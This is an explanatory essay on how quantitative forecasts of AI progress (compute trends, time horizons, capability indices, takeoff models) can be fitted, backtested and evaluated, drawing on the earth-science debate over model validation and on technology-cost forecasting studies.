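# Validating and backtesting quantitative models of AI progress

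## What AI progress models predict, and when each prediction can be checked

Quantitative models of AI progress use equations to turn measured trends, such as the growth of spending on chips, into dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Some predict next year's test scores, while others predict the year in which AI will take over all the programming at a leading AI company and how fast capabilities will rise after that. Validating a model means determining how much to trust its forecasts. One way to do this is backtesting, in which a forecaster applies the model using only information available by some past date, then compares its forecasts with what happened.

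In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment, but that the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation. Part of the reason is that the forecasts people care about most resolve last, so most checks have to use quantities that can be measured sooner.

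### The basic quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which makes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as algorithms improve. Forecasters often state it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI took a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, from the history of computer vision. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take 4 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²³ in five years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. A developer who repeated the 2023 run two years later,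 with the same number of operations but newer algorithms, would have used 2.4 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

Effective compute can't be measured directly, because "a fixed level of performance" requires a way to measure performance. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but any single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both score very high on the much easier WinoGrande.

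Ho and colleagues address this problem by placing all models and benchmarks on one scale. They fit the equation score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 2, GPT-4 (C = 1.60) would score about 31% and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) about 79%. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

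The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, writing a script to convert some data files takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. They then ran each AI about eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, which was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3.

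An AI with a 110-minute horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. If an engineer finishes in one week what used to take two, the uplift is 2. The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put uplift in August 2026 at 2, guessed that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and set the milestone at an uplift of 20. For (uplift − 1) to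 grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain, since the evidence Kokotajlo weighed ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

### Four families of model

Compute-requirement models estimate how much effective compute a transformative or human-level AI needs, then project when a developer will be able to afford it. The best-known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra based the requirement on the compute it would take to train something like a human brain, added a forecast of algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median of 2050. Epoch AI's version derives the requirement from a scaling law, an equation that links a language model's errors to its size and training data. It then runs many simulations, drawing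 spending growth, chip improvement, algorithmic progress and the requirement at random for each. In each simulation, transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of simulations in which it has arrived by then, which is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

In those models, progress comes from outside and AI does nothing to hasten it. Takeoff models add the feedback. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) splits AI research and development into many tasks and automates them as effective compute grows. The automated labour speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute again. The AI Futures Model has a similar loop, with separate treatment of coding and of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99%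 AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) strips the loop to eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its core fits in two lines:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

Here S is software efficiency and S′ its rate of growth, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets L/(1 − f) of labour, which is twice as much when half the tasks are automated and a hundred times as much at 99%. More labour makes S grow faster, while β makes each further gain harder. As effective compute, C·S, passes E, the level at which AI can do half the tasks, f rises along an S-curve with steepness v. The higher f puts more labour on each remaining task, and the loop repeats. Thomas Kwa, who created the model, wanted to backtest it on data from before 2026 but thought this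 was probably infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. There is therefore almost no historical data for testing this feedback loop, which distinguishes takeoff models from other models of AI progress.

Extrapolations of capability trends extend past growth without modelling its causes. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings. At that rate, the first month-long horizon would arrive near the end of 2028, and the paper's own range is mid-2028 to mid-2031. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. METR updated the series in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from that update a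 doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of about a working week. The same method has also been applied to revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of frontier AI companies, about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

Growth models come from economic history and need not include AI. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, for example, extrapolates gross world product. In the explosive versions, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, and the modeled economy becomes infinite on a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity. Because no real economy becomes infinite,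 those who take the models seriously read the date as a sign that growth could speed up enormously, probably through advanced AI. The models are relevant to AI forecasting because forecasters, as Sarma and colleagues note, often define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

### When the forecasts come due

The predictions of all four model families fall into three tiers. Inputs are the resources used to make AI, such as spending and compute. Intermediate indicators, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, measure what the resulting systems can do or earn. Final outputs are the date of full automation and the length of the takeoff that follows it.

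| Tier | Quantity | Example of a forecast | When it can be compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Training compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 (METR) | Every year, once outsiders have estimated the latest runs |
| Input | Algorithmic progress | Software efficiency grows 5-fold a year as of January 2026 (METR) | With a lag: it takes an older and a newer model of equal performance |
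| Indicator | ECI | 15 points a year from 161 (AI Futures Project) | Within months of a model's release, after it has taken several benchmarks |
| Indicator | Time horizon | One working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 (Kwa and colleagues) | Soon after each release, while long enough tasks exist |
| Indicator | Revenue | Leading AI company's revenue grows 5- to 7-fold a year (AI Futures Project) | Every few months |
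| Indicator | Coding uplift | (Uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months (AI Futures Project) | Whenever someone runs a trial or a staff survey |
| Final | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 (METR) | On arrival, or in the 2030s if it is late |
| Final | Length of takeoff | 26% chance of under a year from Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI Futures Project, 2025) | Only after the Automated Coder exists |
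| Final | Transformative AI | Median of 2050 (Cotra) | On arrival, or after mid-century |

When a model's final output is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, an early arrival shows immediately that the forecast was too slow, but the milestone's continued absence may show very little for decades. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so its absence in 2060 would not contradict that forecast.

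Some final outputs may still be checkable soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human AI researchers dispensable, will probably arrive during 2027, which would allow a check in about a year. However, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down, 2027 could pass without such an AI and the forecast would not be refuted.

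How a forecast should be checked also depends on which event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in ordinary products and work, and its measurable effect on society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Checking a forecast of one of these events against data on the other would produce a spurious error.

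When a capability first exists, it may also be visible only inside the company that built it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. An event can therefore happen well before outsiders can confirm it.

### Fitting, backtesting, hindcasting and forward testing

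People say "the model matches the data" to describe several different kinds of success, which are easier to distinguish with a made-up example. Suppose the best AI's time horizon at the end of each year from 2019 to 2025 was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 48 and 144 minutes, so it doubled every year until 2023 and tripled every year after that.

Fitting means choosing the curve that best matches data already in hand. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all seven values implies growth of 2.2-fold a year and comes within roughly a third of every value. This doesn't test how well the line predicts, because all seven values were used to fit it. The line also averages over the change of pace in 2024.

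A backtest withholds some known outcomes from a model and checks its forecasts against them. The forecast origin is the date after which no data may enter. If the origin is the end of 2023, the five values up to then double exactly each year, so the method forecasts 32 minutes for 2024 and 64 for 2025. The actual 2025 value, 144 minutes, is 2.25 times the forecast. Refitting with the origin at the end of 2024 raises the 2025 forecast to 84 minutes, still well below 144. Repeating the exercise from successive origins is called a rolling-origin test. A strict backtest also uses the figures as they stood at the origin (the data vintage), because later revisions can reflect information that wasn't available then.

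A hindcast runs a whole model from an earlier starting point. Suppose the model has two links: effective compute triples every year, and each tripling doubles the time horizon. Starting from 4 minutes at the end of 2021, it predicts 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes for the next four years, so it misses 2024 and 2025 just as the trend line did. But the hindcast also lets us check each link separately. If the record shows that effective compute grew 5.7-fold in each of those two years, the second link predicts that the horizon would triple each year, as it did. That would mean the link from compute to capability was sound and the error came from the compute projection.

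Backtests and hindcasts are weakened by what the model's designer already knows. Someone designing a model in 2026 knows that the series sped up in 2024, and may choose an upward-bending curve for that reason. Data the designer already knew about are only pseudo-out-of-sample, even if they were held back from the fit.

A forward test removes this doubt but takes longer, because the forecaster publishes a prediction first and compares it with the result later. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who extends the line through all seven points would publish about 240 minutes for the end of 2026, while one who trusts the recent tripling would publish 432. Neither could change the number afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) ran this kind of test on *AI 2027*, a scenario full of dated predictions that they had published with others in April 2025. In *I underestimated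 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) tested a forecast from January 2026 that the longest measured time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra revisited the forecast in March, ten months early, because it already looked much too low.

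## Whether a model of an open system can be validated

Earth scientists have long disputed how much a successful backtest or forward test should raise confidence in a model's other forecasts. US regulators wanted assurance about models of proposed nuclear waste sites. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that a match with observations gives only partial support. They thought the same was doubtless true of many economic models. Models of AI progress closely resemble economic models, since they also deal with spending, labour and research output.

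### Verification, validation, calibration and confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" to mean demonstrating that a model is true. They use "validate" for the weaker claim that a model is legitimate, meaning that it is internally consistent and has no known or detectable flaws. They would call a general-purpose computer program valid, but not its results for a particular site, because those also depend on the inputs. The US Department of Energy had defined validation much more strongly, as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

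Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches the observations. A successful prediction confirms a model, meaning that it makes the model more probable but does not prove it.

Calibration and testing are easy to confuse. Some hydrologists split their data in two, tuned their model on one part, and called the comparison with the other part "verification". The comparison usually went badly, so they tuned the model again, and the held-back data became part of the calibration. A forecaster who tries five growth curves against held-back AI results from 2025 and publishes the best fit has also used those results for calibration.

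### Verifying the code

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that a program correctly implements the model its developer intended. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache's description of verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

A check of this kind can succeed or fail outright. Take METR's eight-parameter model of AI research. With automation switched off (f = 0) and labour and compute held constant, its growth equation reduces to S′ = k·S^(1 − β), where k is a constant. This has an exact solution:

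S^β = S₀^β + β·k·t

If software efficiency S starts at 1, with k = 1 and β = 0.5, it should reach 36 after ten years. A program that updates S only once a year gives about 31, because it ignores the growth within each year. Someone could find this error without knowing anything about AI. Someone could also find the graphing error in *AI 2027* without waiting for events.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that mathematical components can pass such tests, since the meanings of the symbols are fixed and nothing outside can interfere, but they point out that people build numerical models for cases without exact solutions. METR's model no longer has the exact solution above once the automation loop is running, so the programmer has to rely on less direct checks, such as halving the time step to see whether the answer changes. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some bugs appear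 only under unusual conditions. A simulated takeoff is such a condition for most code. Even a program with no bugs would not be evidence that AI research follows the equation.

### Open systems

The case against validation begins with the claim that natural systems are never closed. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, since it didn't allow for everything that could affect the outcome.

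A groundwater model is incomplete in the same way, because its inputs are only partly known and even its measurements depend on assumptions. When a forecast fails, the modeler often can't tell whether the central idea or one of these assumptions was wrong. Similarly, if AI time horizons turn out much longer than forecast, the forecast's growth rate may have been too low, or the test tasks may have become a poor measure of performance on long work.

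A model's past success doesn't guarantee future success either, because conditions can change. In a review of five groundwater models that researchers had checked years later, none had predicted accurately. *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, a later essay by Oreskes, adds that the hydrologist Leonard Konikow traced such failures to unexpected changes in outside influences, often human ones such as pumping, irrigation and the growth of cities.

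Rykiel replies that this argument defines validation too strictly. He takes validation to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements, which doesn't require showing that the model is true. The modeler has to specify the purpose, the criteria and the context beforehand. A specification for a trend model of AI might require it to forecast the longest time horizon six months ahead, to within a factor of 1.5, in at least eight cases out of ten, while training compute keeps growing at roughly its recent pace. The modeler can then test whether the model meets that standard. If the context changes, someone has to validate the model again, but the earlier result still holds for the earlier context.

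This seems right, and it makes validation possible for many short-range forecasts. But the long-range AI forecasts people want cover a period when the context will have changed, perhaps because AIs will be doing most of the research, and nobody can revalidate a model for that period in advance.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, separates direct tests, which try a model in the kind of situation where people will use it, from indirect tests, which try it elsewhere. For example, scientists test a model of radioactive fallout on other materials in other places rather than wait for a reactor breach. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result gives the model only weak support. A takeoff model that fits data from before AI automated much research has passed an indirect test, and it is uncertain how much that result transfers to takeoff.

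### Different models, same date

Even without surprises from outside, a successful forecast alone may not identify the right model, because different models can produce the same output. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes two simulations of the beech forests that once covered central Europe. Both reproduce the forests' patchwork of old and young trees, but by different mechanisms. In one, when an old beech falls, sunlight kills the newly exposed tree to its north. The other represents the forest in vertical layers and adds windstorms that topple the tallest trees.

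The same problem is easy to construct for AI. Suppose two forecasters agree that the largest training run at the start of 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, but disagree about how fast effective compute grows and how much of it transformative AI requires.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 10-fold a year | 32-fold a year |
| Effective compute required | 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
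| Forecast arrival | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 |
| Effective compute at the start of 2027 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Arrival if growth slows to 3.2-fold a year from 2029 | Start of 2035 | Start of 2038 |

Model A has six orders of magnitude to cover at one a year, and model B has nine at one and a half a year, so both take six years. Many other pairs of numbers would give the same date. If transformative AI does arrive at the start of 2032, both forecasters can claim success, although at most one has the right numbers. If model B is right, model A's requirement is a thousand times too low and its growth rate is too slow, and the two errors cancel exactly. Oreskes and colleagues warn that there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled.

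This matters a great deal to a government considering a cap on compute growth, but not to someone who only wants the date and expects growth to continue undisturbed. The slowdown in the last row delays the date by three years under model A and six under model B. Rykiel cites the ecologist Caswell's view that the same model can be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory, and model A would be a fair example. Parker objects to the phrase "confirming the model" because it encourages people to trust all of a model's outputs once one of them has proved correct.

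Checking the components separately only partly helps. By the start of 2027 the two models differ threefold on effective compute, which good measurements might detect. If the measurements support 32-fold growth, Model A's forecaster can adopt that faster rate, keep the requirement of 10³³ FLOP, and move the arrival date up to 2030. This corrects the growth rate but doesn't test the requirement, which can be tested only when developers reach 10³³ FLOP and transformative AI either appears or doesn't.

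### Building trust through successive tests

In *Algorithm for Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues propose a procedure that takes rival explanations into account. They begin with some level of trust in a model and multiply it after each test by a factor F. One version is

F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

Here p measures how well the model fits the new observations, q is the same measure for all other conceivable models, and c measures how novel and important the test is. The function tanh levels off at 1, so no single success can raise trust more than about threefold. If rival models fit just as well, then p/q = 1 and F = 1, so trust does not change. When models A and B are compared with each other, the arrival of AI in 2032 would therefore not raise trust in either.

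The method gives most weight to tests that explore new conditions. Sornette and colleagues suggest p/q = 10 for a good fit, with c = 1 for a marginally useful test and c = 100 for an important new one. A good fit then multiplies trust by 1.16 on a marginal test and by 2.9 on an important one. If each further quarter of a familiar AI trend counts as a marginal test, six correct forecasts in a row raise trust 2.4-fold, less than the 2.9-fold increase from one success under new conditions, such as a sharp fall in investment. Failures change trust far more than successes do. A poor fit (p/q = 0.1) on an important new test cuts trust to about 0.04% of its previous level, and recovering from that would take eight important successes.

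In the procedure's main example, quantum mechanics, seven successful tests multiply trust by about 1,400. Several of those tests confirmed effects that classical physics had ruled out. Physicists could design such experiments, but AI forecasters mostly have to wait for new conditions to arise. The numbers also depend on judgment, because experts have to decide how novel a test is and nobody can list every conceivable rival to set q. The procedure is probably most useful for making those judgments explicit, so that others can notice if a forecaster counts the same kind of success twenty times.

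### What a successful prediction can support

Oreskes and colleagues also raise a logical objection. A modeler who concludes that a model is true because its prediction came true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, an author plans to stay home and work if it rains. Finding the author at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because the author may have stayed in to work despite good weather.

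A Bayesian would reply that finding the author at home is still evidence of rain. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain, and the author stays home on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. The author is then three times as likely to be at home if it is raining, which gives a Bayes factor of 3. The odds of rain rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability rises from 20% to 43%. That helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, even though it doesn't prove that it is raining.

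The disagreement is smaller than the word "impossible" suggests. Oreskes and colleagues themselves write that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that more numerous and varied successes make a model more probable. Sornette and colleagues call the impossibility of proof "hardly news" to statisticians, who have long taught that a test can fail to reject a hypothesis but can't prove it.

However, degrees of confirmation don't solve the problem of models A and B. If both assign the same probability to arrival in 2032, observing it gives a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Even when two growth curves eventually diverge, early data may barely distinguish them.

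Forecasters simplify their models on purpose and know from the start that they are not strictly true, so a probability assigned to a model can't be the probability that it is true. METR's model, for example, reduces all of AI research to two equations. Parker therefore recommends testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and Weisberg similarly treats validation as confirming claims about how a model relates to the world. A claim such as "this model can forecast next year's compute to within a factor of two" could be true, and evidence can raise or lower its probability.

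### Evaluation instead of validation

In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, Oreskes (1998) argues for replacing the word "validation" with "evaluation", which leaves open the possibility of a bad result. Calling a model validated suggests that someone has demonstrated its predictive reliability, which nobody can do for a model of a complex natural system before it is used. Oreskes remarks that if Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy had run on a computer, its users would have had every right to call it validated, because it fitted the observations well.

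The suggestion caught on to some extent. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) calls "evaluation" the contemporary term and notes that some older terms imply a one-time approval. In geochemistry, Nordstrom (2012) strongly discouraged using "validation" when discussing a model's reliability. Rykiel had objected to an earlier proposal to say "confirmation" instead, because dictionaries list "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms.

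Rykiel is right about the dictionary meaning of "validated", but regulators and journalists may take the word as a promise the modeler never intended. Oreskes describes the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The National Weather Service issued two flood outlooks, of 47.5 and 49 feet, with qualitative disclaimers. Local officials treated the numbers as facts, and residents prepared for up to 51 feet. The river crested at 54.11 feet and did $1–2 billion of damage. A "validated" arrival date for transformative AI would invite the same mistake, even with caveats. It is safer to name the forecast, the range of conditions and the standard it met, as Rykiel asked of validation.

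### What keeps AI development open

According to Oreskes, a model can be open in its inputs, its equations, and its conceptualization (what it includes and leaves out). Models of AI development are open in all three.

Investment and policy are inputs that people can change at will. Compute-requirement models take spending growth as an external input, much as a groundwater model takes the rate of pumping. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues explicitly assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts influence investment, so forecasts can also affect their own inputs. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of models of large energy systems, points out that human decisions make hindcasts harder too. A faithful replay would require knowing exactly what information each decision maker had at the time, which the review considers impossible.

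New training methods can change what a model of AI progress ought to include. A model that treats training compute as the only source of capability leaves out the compute that systems such as o1 use to reason before answering. A developer could also find a method that makes the old relationship between compute and performance obsolete, and forecasters would have little warning of this from past data.

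A model's equations may hold while people do AI research but fail when AIs do most of it, for instance if experiments become the bottleneck. Adding more detail is an imperfect remedy, because each process added for realism brings parameters that someone must estimate and makes it harder to tell what a successful test has confirmed. Oreskes calls this the complexity paradox. METR's model has eight parameters and leaves out things that the AI Futures Model includes with its 33, but having fewer parameters gives their errors fewer ways to cancel.

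Some parts of the system are still closed enough for validation in Rykiel's sense. Oreskes finds that successful prediction in science is largely confined to systems with few measurable variables or with events that repeat, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The US National Weather Service, for example, makes 10 million forecasts a year. AI forecasters get far fewer attempts, but new models appear often enough to build a track record for forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead. Forecasts of compute over the next year are also good candidates for validation, because developers have to order chips and build data centers well in advance. There is no such track record for forecasts of the compute required for transformative AI, and developers will only discover the true value once the forecast is no longer needed.

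## Testing trend extrapolations on held-back data

Building a track record of short-range forecasts takes years, but a backtest gives a rough substitute immediately. Backtests suit simple trend extrapolations best, because a computer can quickly refit a line at every past date and nobody has to reconstruct what an expert would have thought at the time.

The choice of held-back data matters. Machine learning researchers usually hold back a random sample, which tests whether a method can fill gaps between cases it has already seen. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows that a method can do well on this kind of test and still extrapolate poorly. It compares methods that estimate an AI model's full benchmark score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. The sophisticated methods beat a plain average over randomly chosen questions when the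 test models resembled those used for fitting, but nearly all did worse than the plain average when they were fitted on weaker models and tested on the strongest 30%.

A curve that fits past data closely can still forecast badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an S-curve fitted the early part of a training run well but overestimated accuracy by about 11 percentage points at a checkpoint with 18 times the compute. METR's exponential trend in time horizons has an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounts for 98% of the variation among 15 frontier models. Yet *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve, which eventually flattens, to the same 15 models. Comparing how closely the two curves fit doesn't show which one forecasts better.

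### Running a rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test has five steps:

1. Choose an early forecast origin that leaves just enough data to fit the method.
2. Fit the method using only the data up to that origin.
3. Forecast the value h steps ahead.
4. Record the error, which is the actual value minus the forecast.
5. Move the origin forward by one step and repeat until the data run out.

The forecaster then averages the errors separately for each h, since a method that works six months ahead may be useless at five years.

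Step 2 commonly uses either an expanding or a fixed window of data. An expanding window includes everything up to the origin, so each fit has more data than the last. A fixed window includes only the most recent stretch, such as the last five years, and drops the oldest data as it adds new data. The expanding window averages out more noise if the trend is stable, while the fixed window adapts faster if the trend has changed.

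The test also needs a naive benchmark, a simple forecast that any serious method should beat. The usual choice is a forecast of no change.

Epoch AI's September 2026 data provide a small example. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 126.2 at both the middle and end of 2023, then 130.0, 142.7, 147.5, 155.1 and 162.5 at half-year intervals. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next value by adding the average half-yearly gain to the latest score. The expanding window averages all the gains so far, and the fixed window averages only the last two.

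| Forecast origin | Expanding window | Fixed window | No change | Actual, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 131.9 | 131.9 | 130.0 | 142.7 |
| End of 2024 | 148.2 | 150.9 | 142.7 | 147.5 |
| Mid-2025 | 152.8 | 156.3 | 147.5 | 155.1 |
| End of 2025 | 160.8 | 161.3 | 155.1 | 162.5 |
| Average size of error | 3.8 | 4.1 | 8.1 | |

Both extrapolations roughly halve the naive error. But about 70% of the expanding window's total error comes from one origin, mid-2024, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would also have underestimated progress over the following year, though only slightly. They said they had deliberately picked the worst moment. Without the mid-2024 origin, average errors fall to 1.5 for the expanding window and 1.9 for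 the fixed one. Four origins are too few to say which window is better.

Whether a forecasting method looks accurate can depend on the naive benchmark it is compared with. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested predictions of how well existing AI models would do on newer test questions, such as questions about more recent papers. Repeating the latest score gave smaller errors than using the average of all past scores, by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. A method could therefore beat the average comfortably and still do worse than repeating the latest score. The best ECI score so far normally only rises, so "no change" is a very weak benchmark for it. A new model of AI progress should also have to beat a forecast that adds the average past gain to the latest best score.

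### How fast errors should grow

Short forecasts are easier to backtest than long ones, so it would help to know how errors change with the forecast horizon. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for this and tested it on a large collection of technologies.

They assumed that a quantity y, such as the logarithm of a technology's cost, follows a random walk with drift:

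y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

Here μ is the drift, the average change per step, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the level from which the next step starts. The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average change over the last m steps, written μ̂. The forecast τ steps ahead is then y(t) + μ̂τ, and its error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t + 1) + … + n(t + τ)]

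The first part comes from getting the drift wrong. Since μ̂ averages m shocks, its variance is K²/m, and multiplying by τ steps makes that τ²K²/m. The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance τK². One part depends on past shocks and the other on future ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 6, the bracket is 1.17 at one step and 26.7 at ten. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is √(26.7/1.17) ≈ 4.8 times as large at ten steps as at one. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the ratio would be only √10, or 3.2. Future shocks cause most of the variance at short horizons, but uncertainty about the drift contributes more once the forecast horizon is longer than the data window (τ > m).

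The seven ECI values above give six changes, averaging 6.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.3. By the formula, the typical error would be 4.6 points half a year ahead and 22 points five years ahead, which is nearly two years of progress at the average pace. The trend would put the ECI at 223 in mid-2031. Because the forecaster must also estimate K from only six changes, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve, and the 95% range is 57 points either way, from 166 to 280. The lower end is barely above the 162.5 that AI had already reached in mid-2026, so a forecaster can hardly rule out near-stagnation from this short history alone. The formula also assumes that the underlying drift never changes.

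Many published AI trends, including METR's and Epoch AI's, are regression lines rather than random walks. A simple regression treats each deviation from the line as temporary, so its forecast range widens much less with the horizon than a random walk's does. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts of technology costs on average, especially at short horizons. If AI progress behaves similarly, the error bands around a straight line through benchmark results are probably too narrow.

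### Backtests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the records were short, often 15 or 20 years, so each provided little evidence about how forecast errors grow. They therefore divided each error by the estimated volatility of its technology, which put the errors on a common scale so they could be pooled.

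They fitted the drift to the five most recent yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record, then moved forward a year and repeated. This is a rolling-origin test with a fixed window, though they call it hindcasting. It produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it implies for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond explained the gap by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. With a carry-over parameter of 0.63, the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors across nearly the whole range of horizons. They had chosen 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so the match in size is a result of fitting, but it is more impressive that one value worked at 20 horizons at once.

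Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead. Longer fitting windows reduced the errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window in the main comparison. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often enough to make the method useless.

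The pooled results made it possible to attach a tested error range to a single forecast. For solar panels, with prices falling by about 10% a year, the forecast gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price. The solar record alone contained too few separate long periods to show whether such a range was reliable.

Wright's law forecasts cost from cumulative production instead of from the date, on the theory that costs fall because manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) backtested it against a plain time trend and found it only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect when production grows exponentially, because the date and the logarithm of cumulative production then rise together. Training compute and release dates have a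 similar relationship in AI, which is a reason not to assume that a compute-based forecast will do much better than a time trend.

### Backtests of AI benchmark scores

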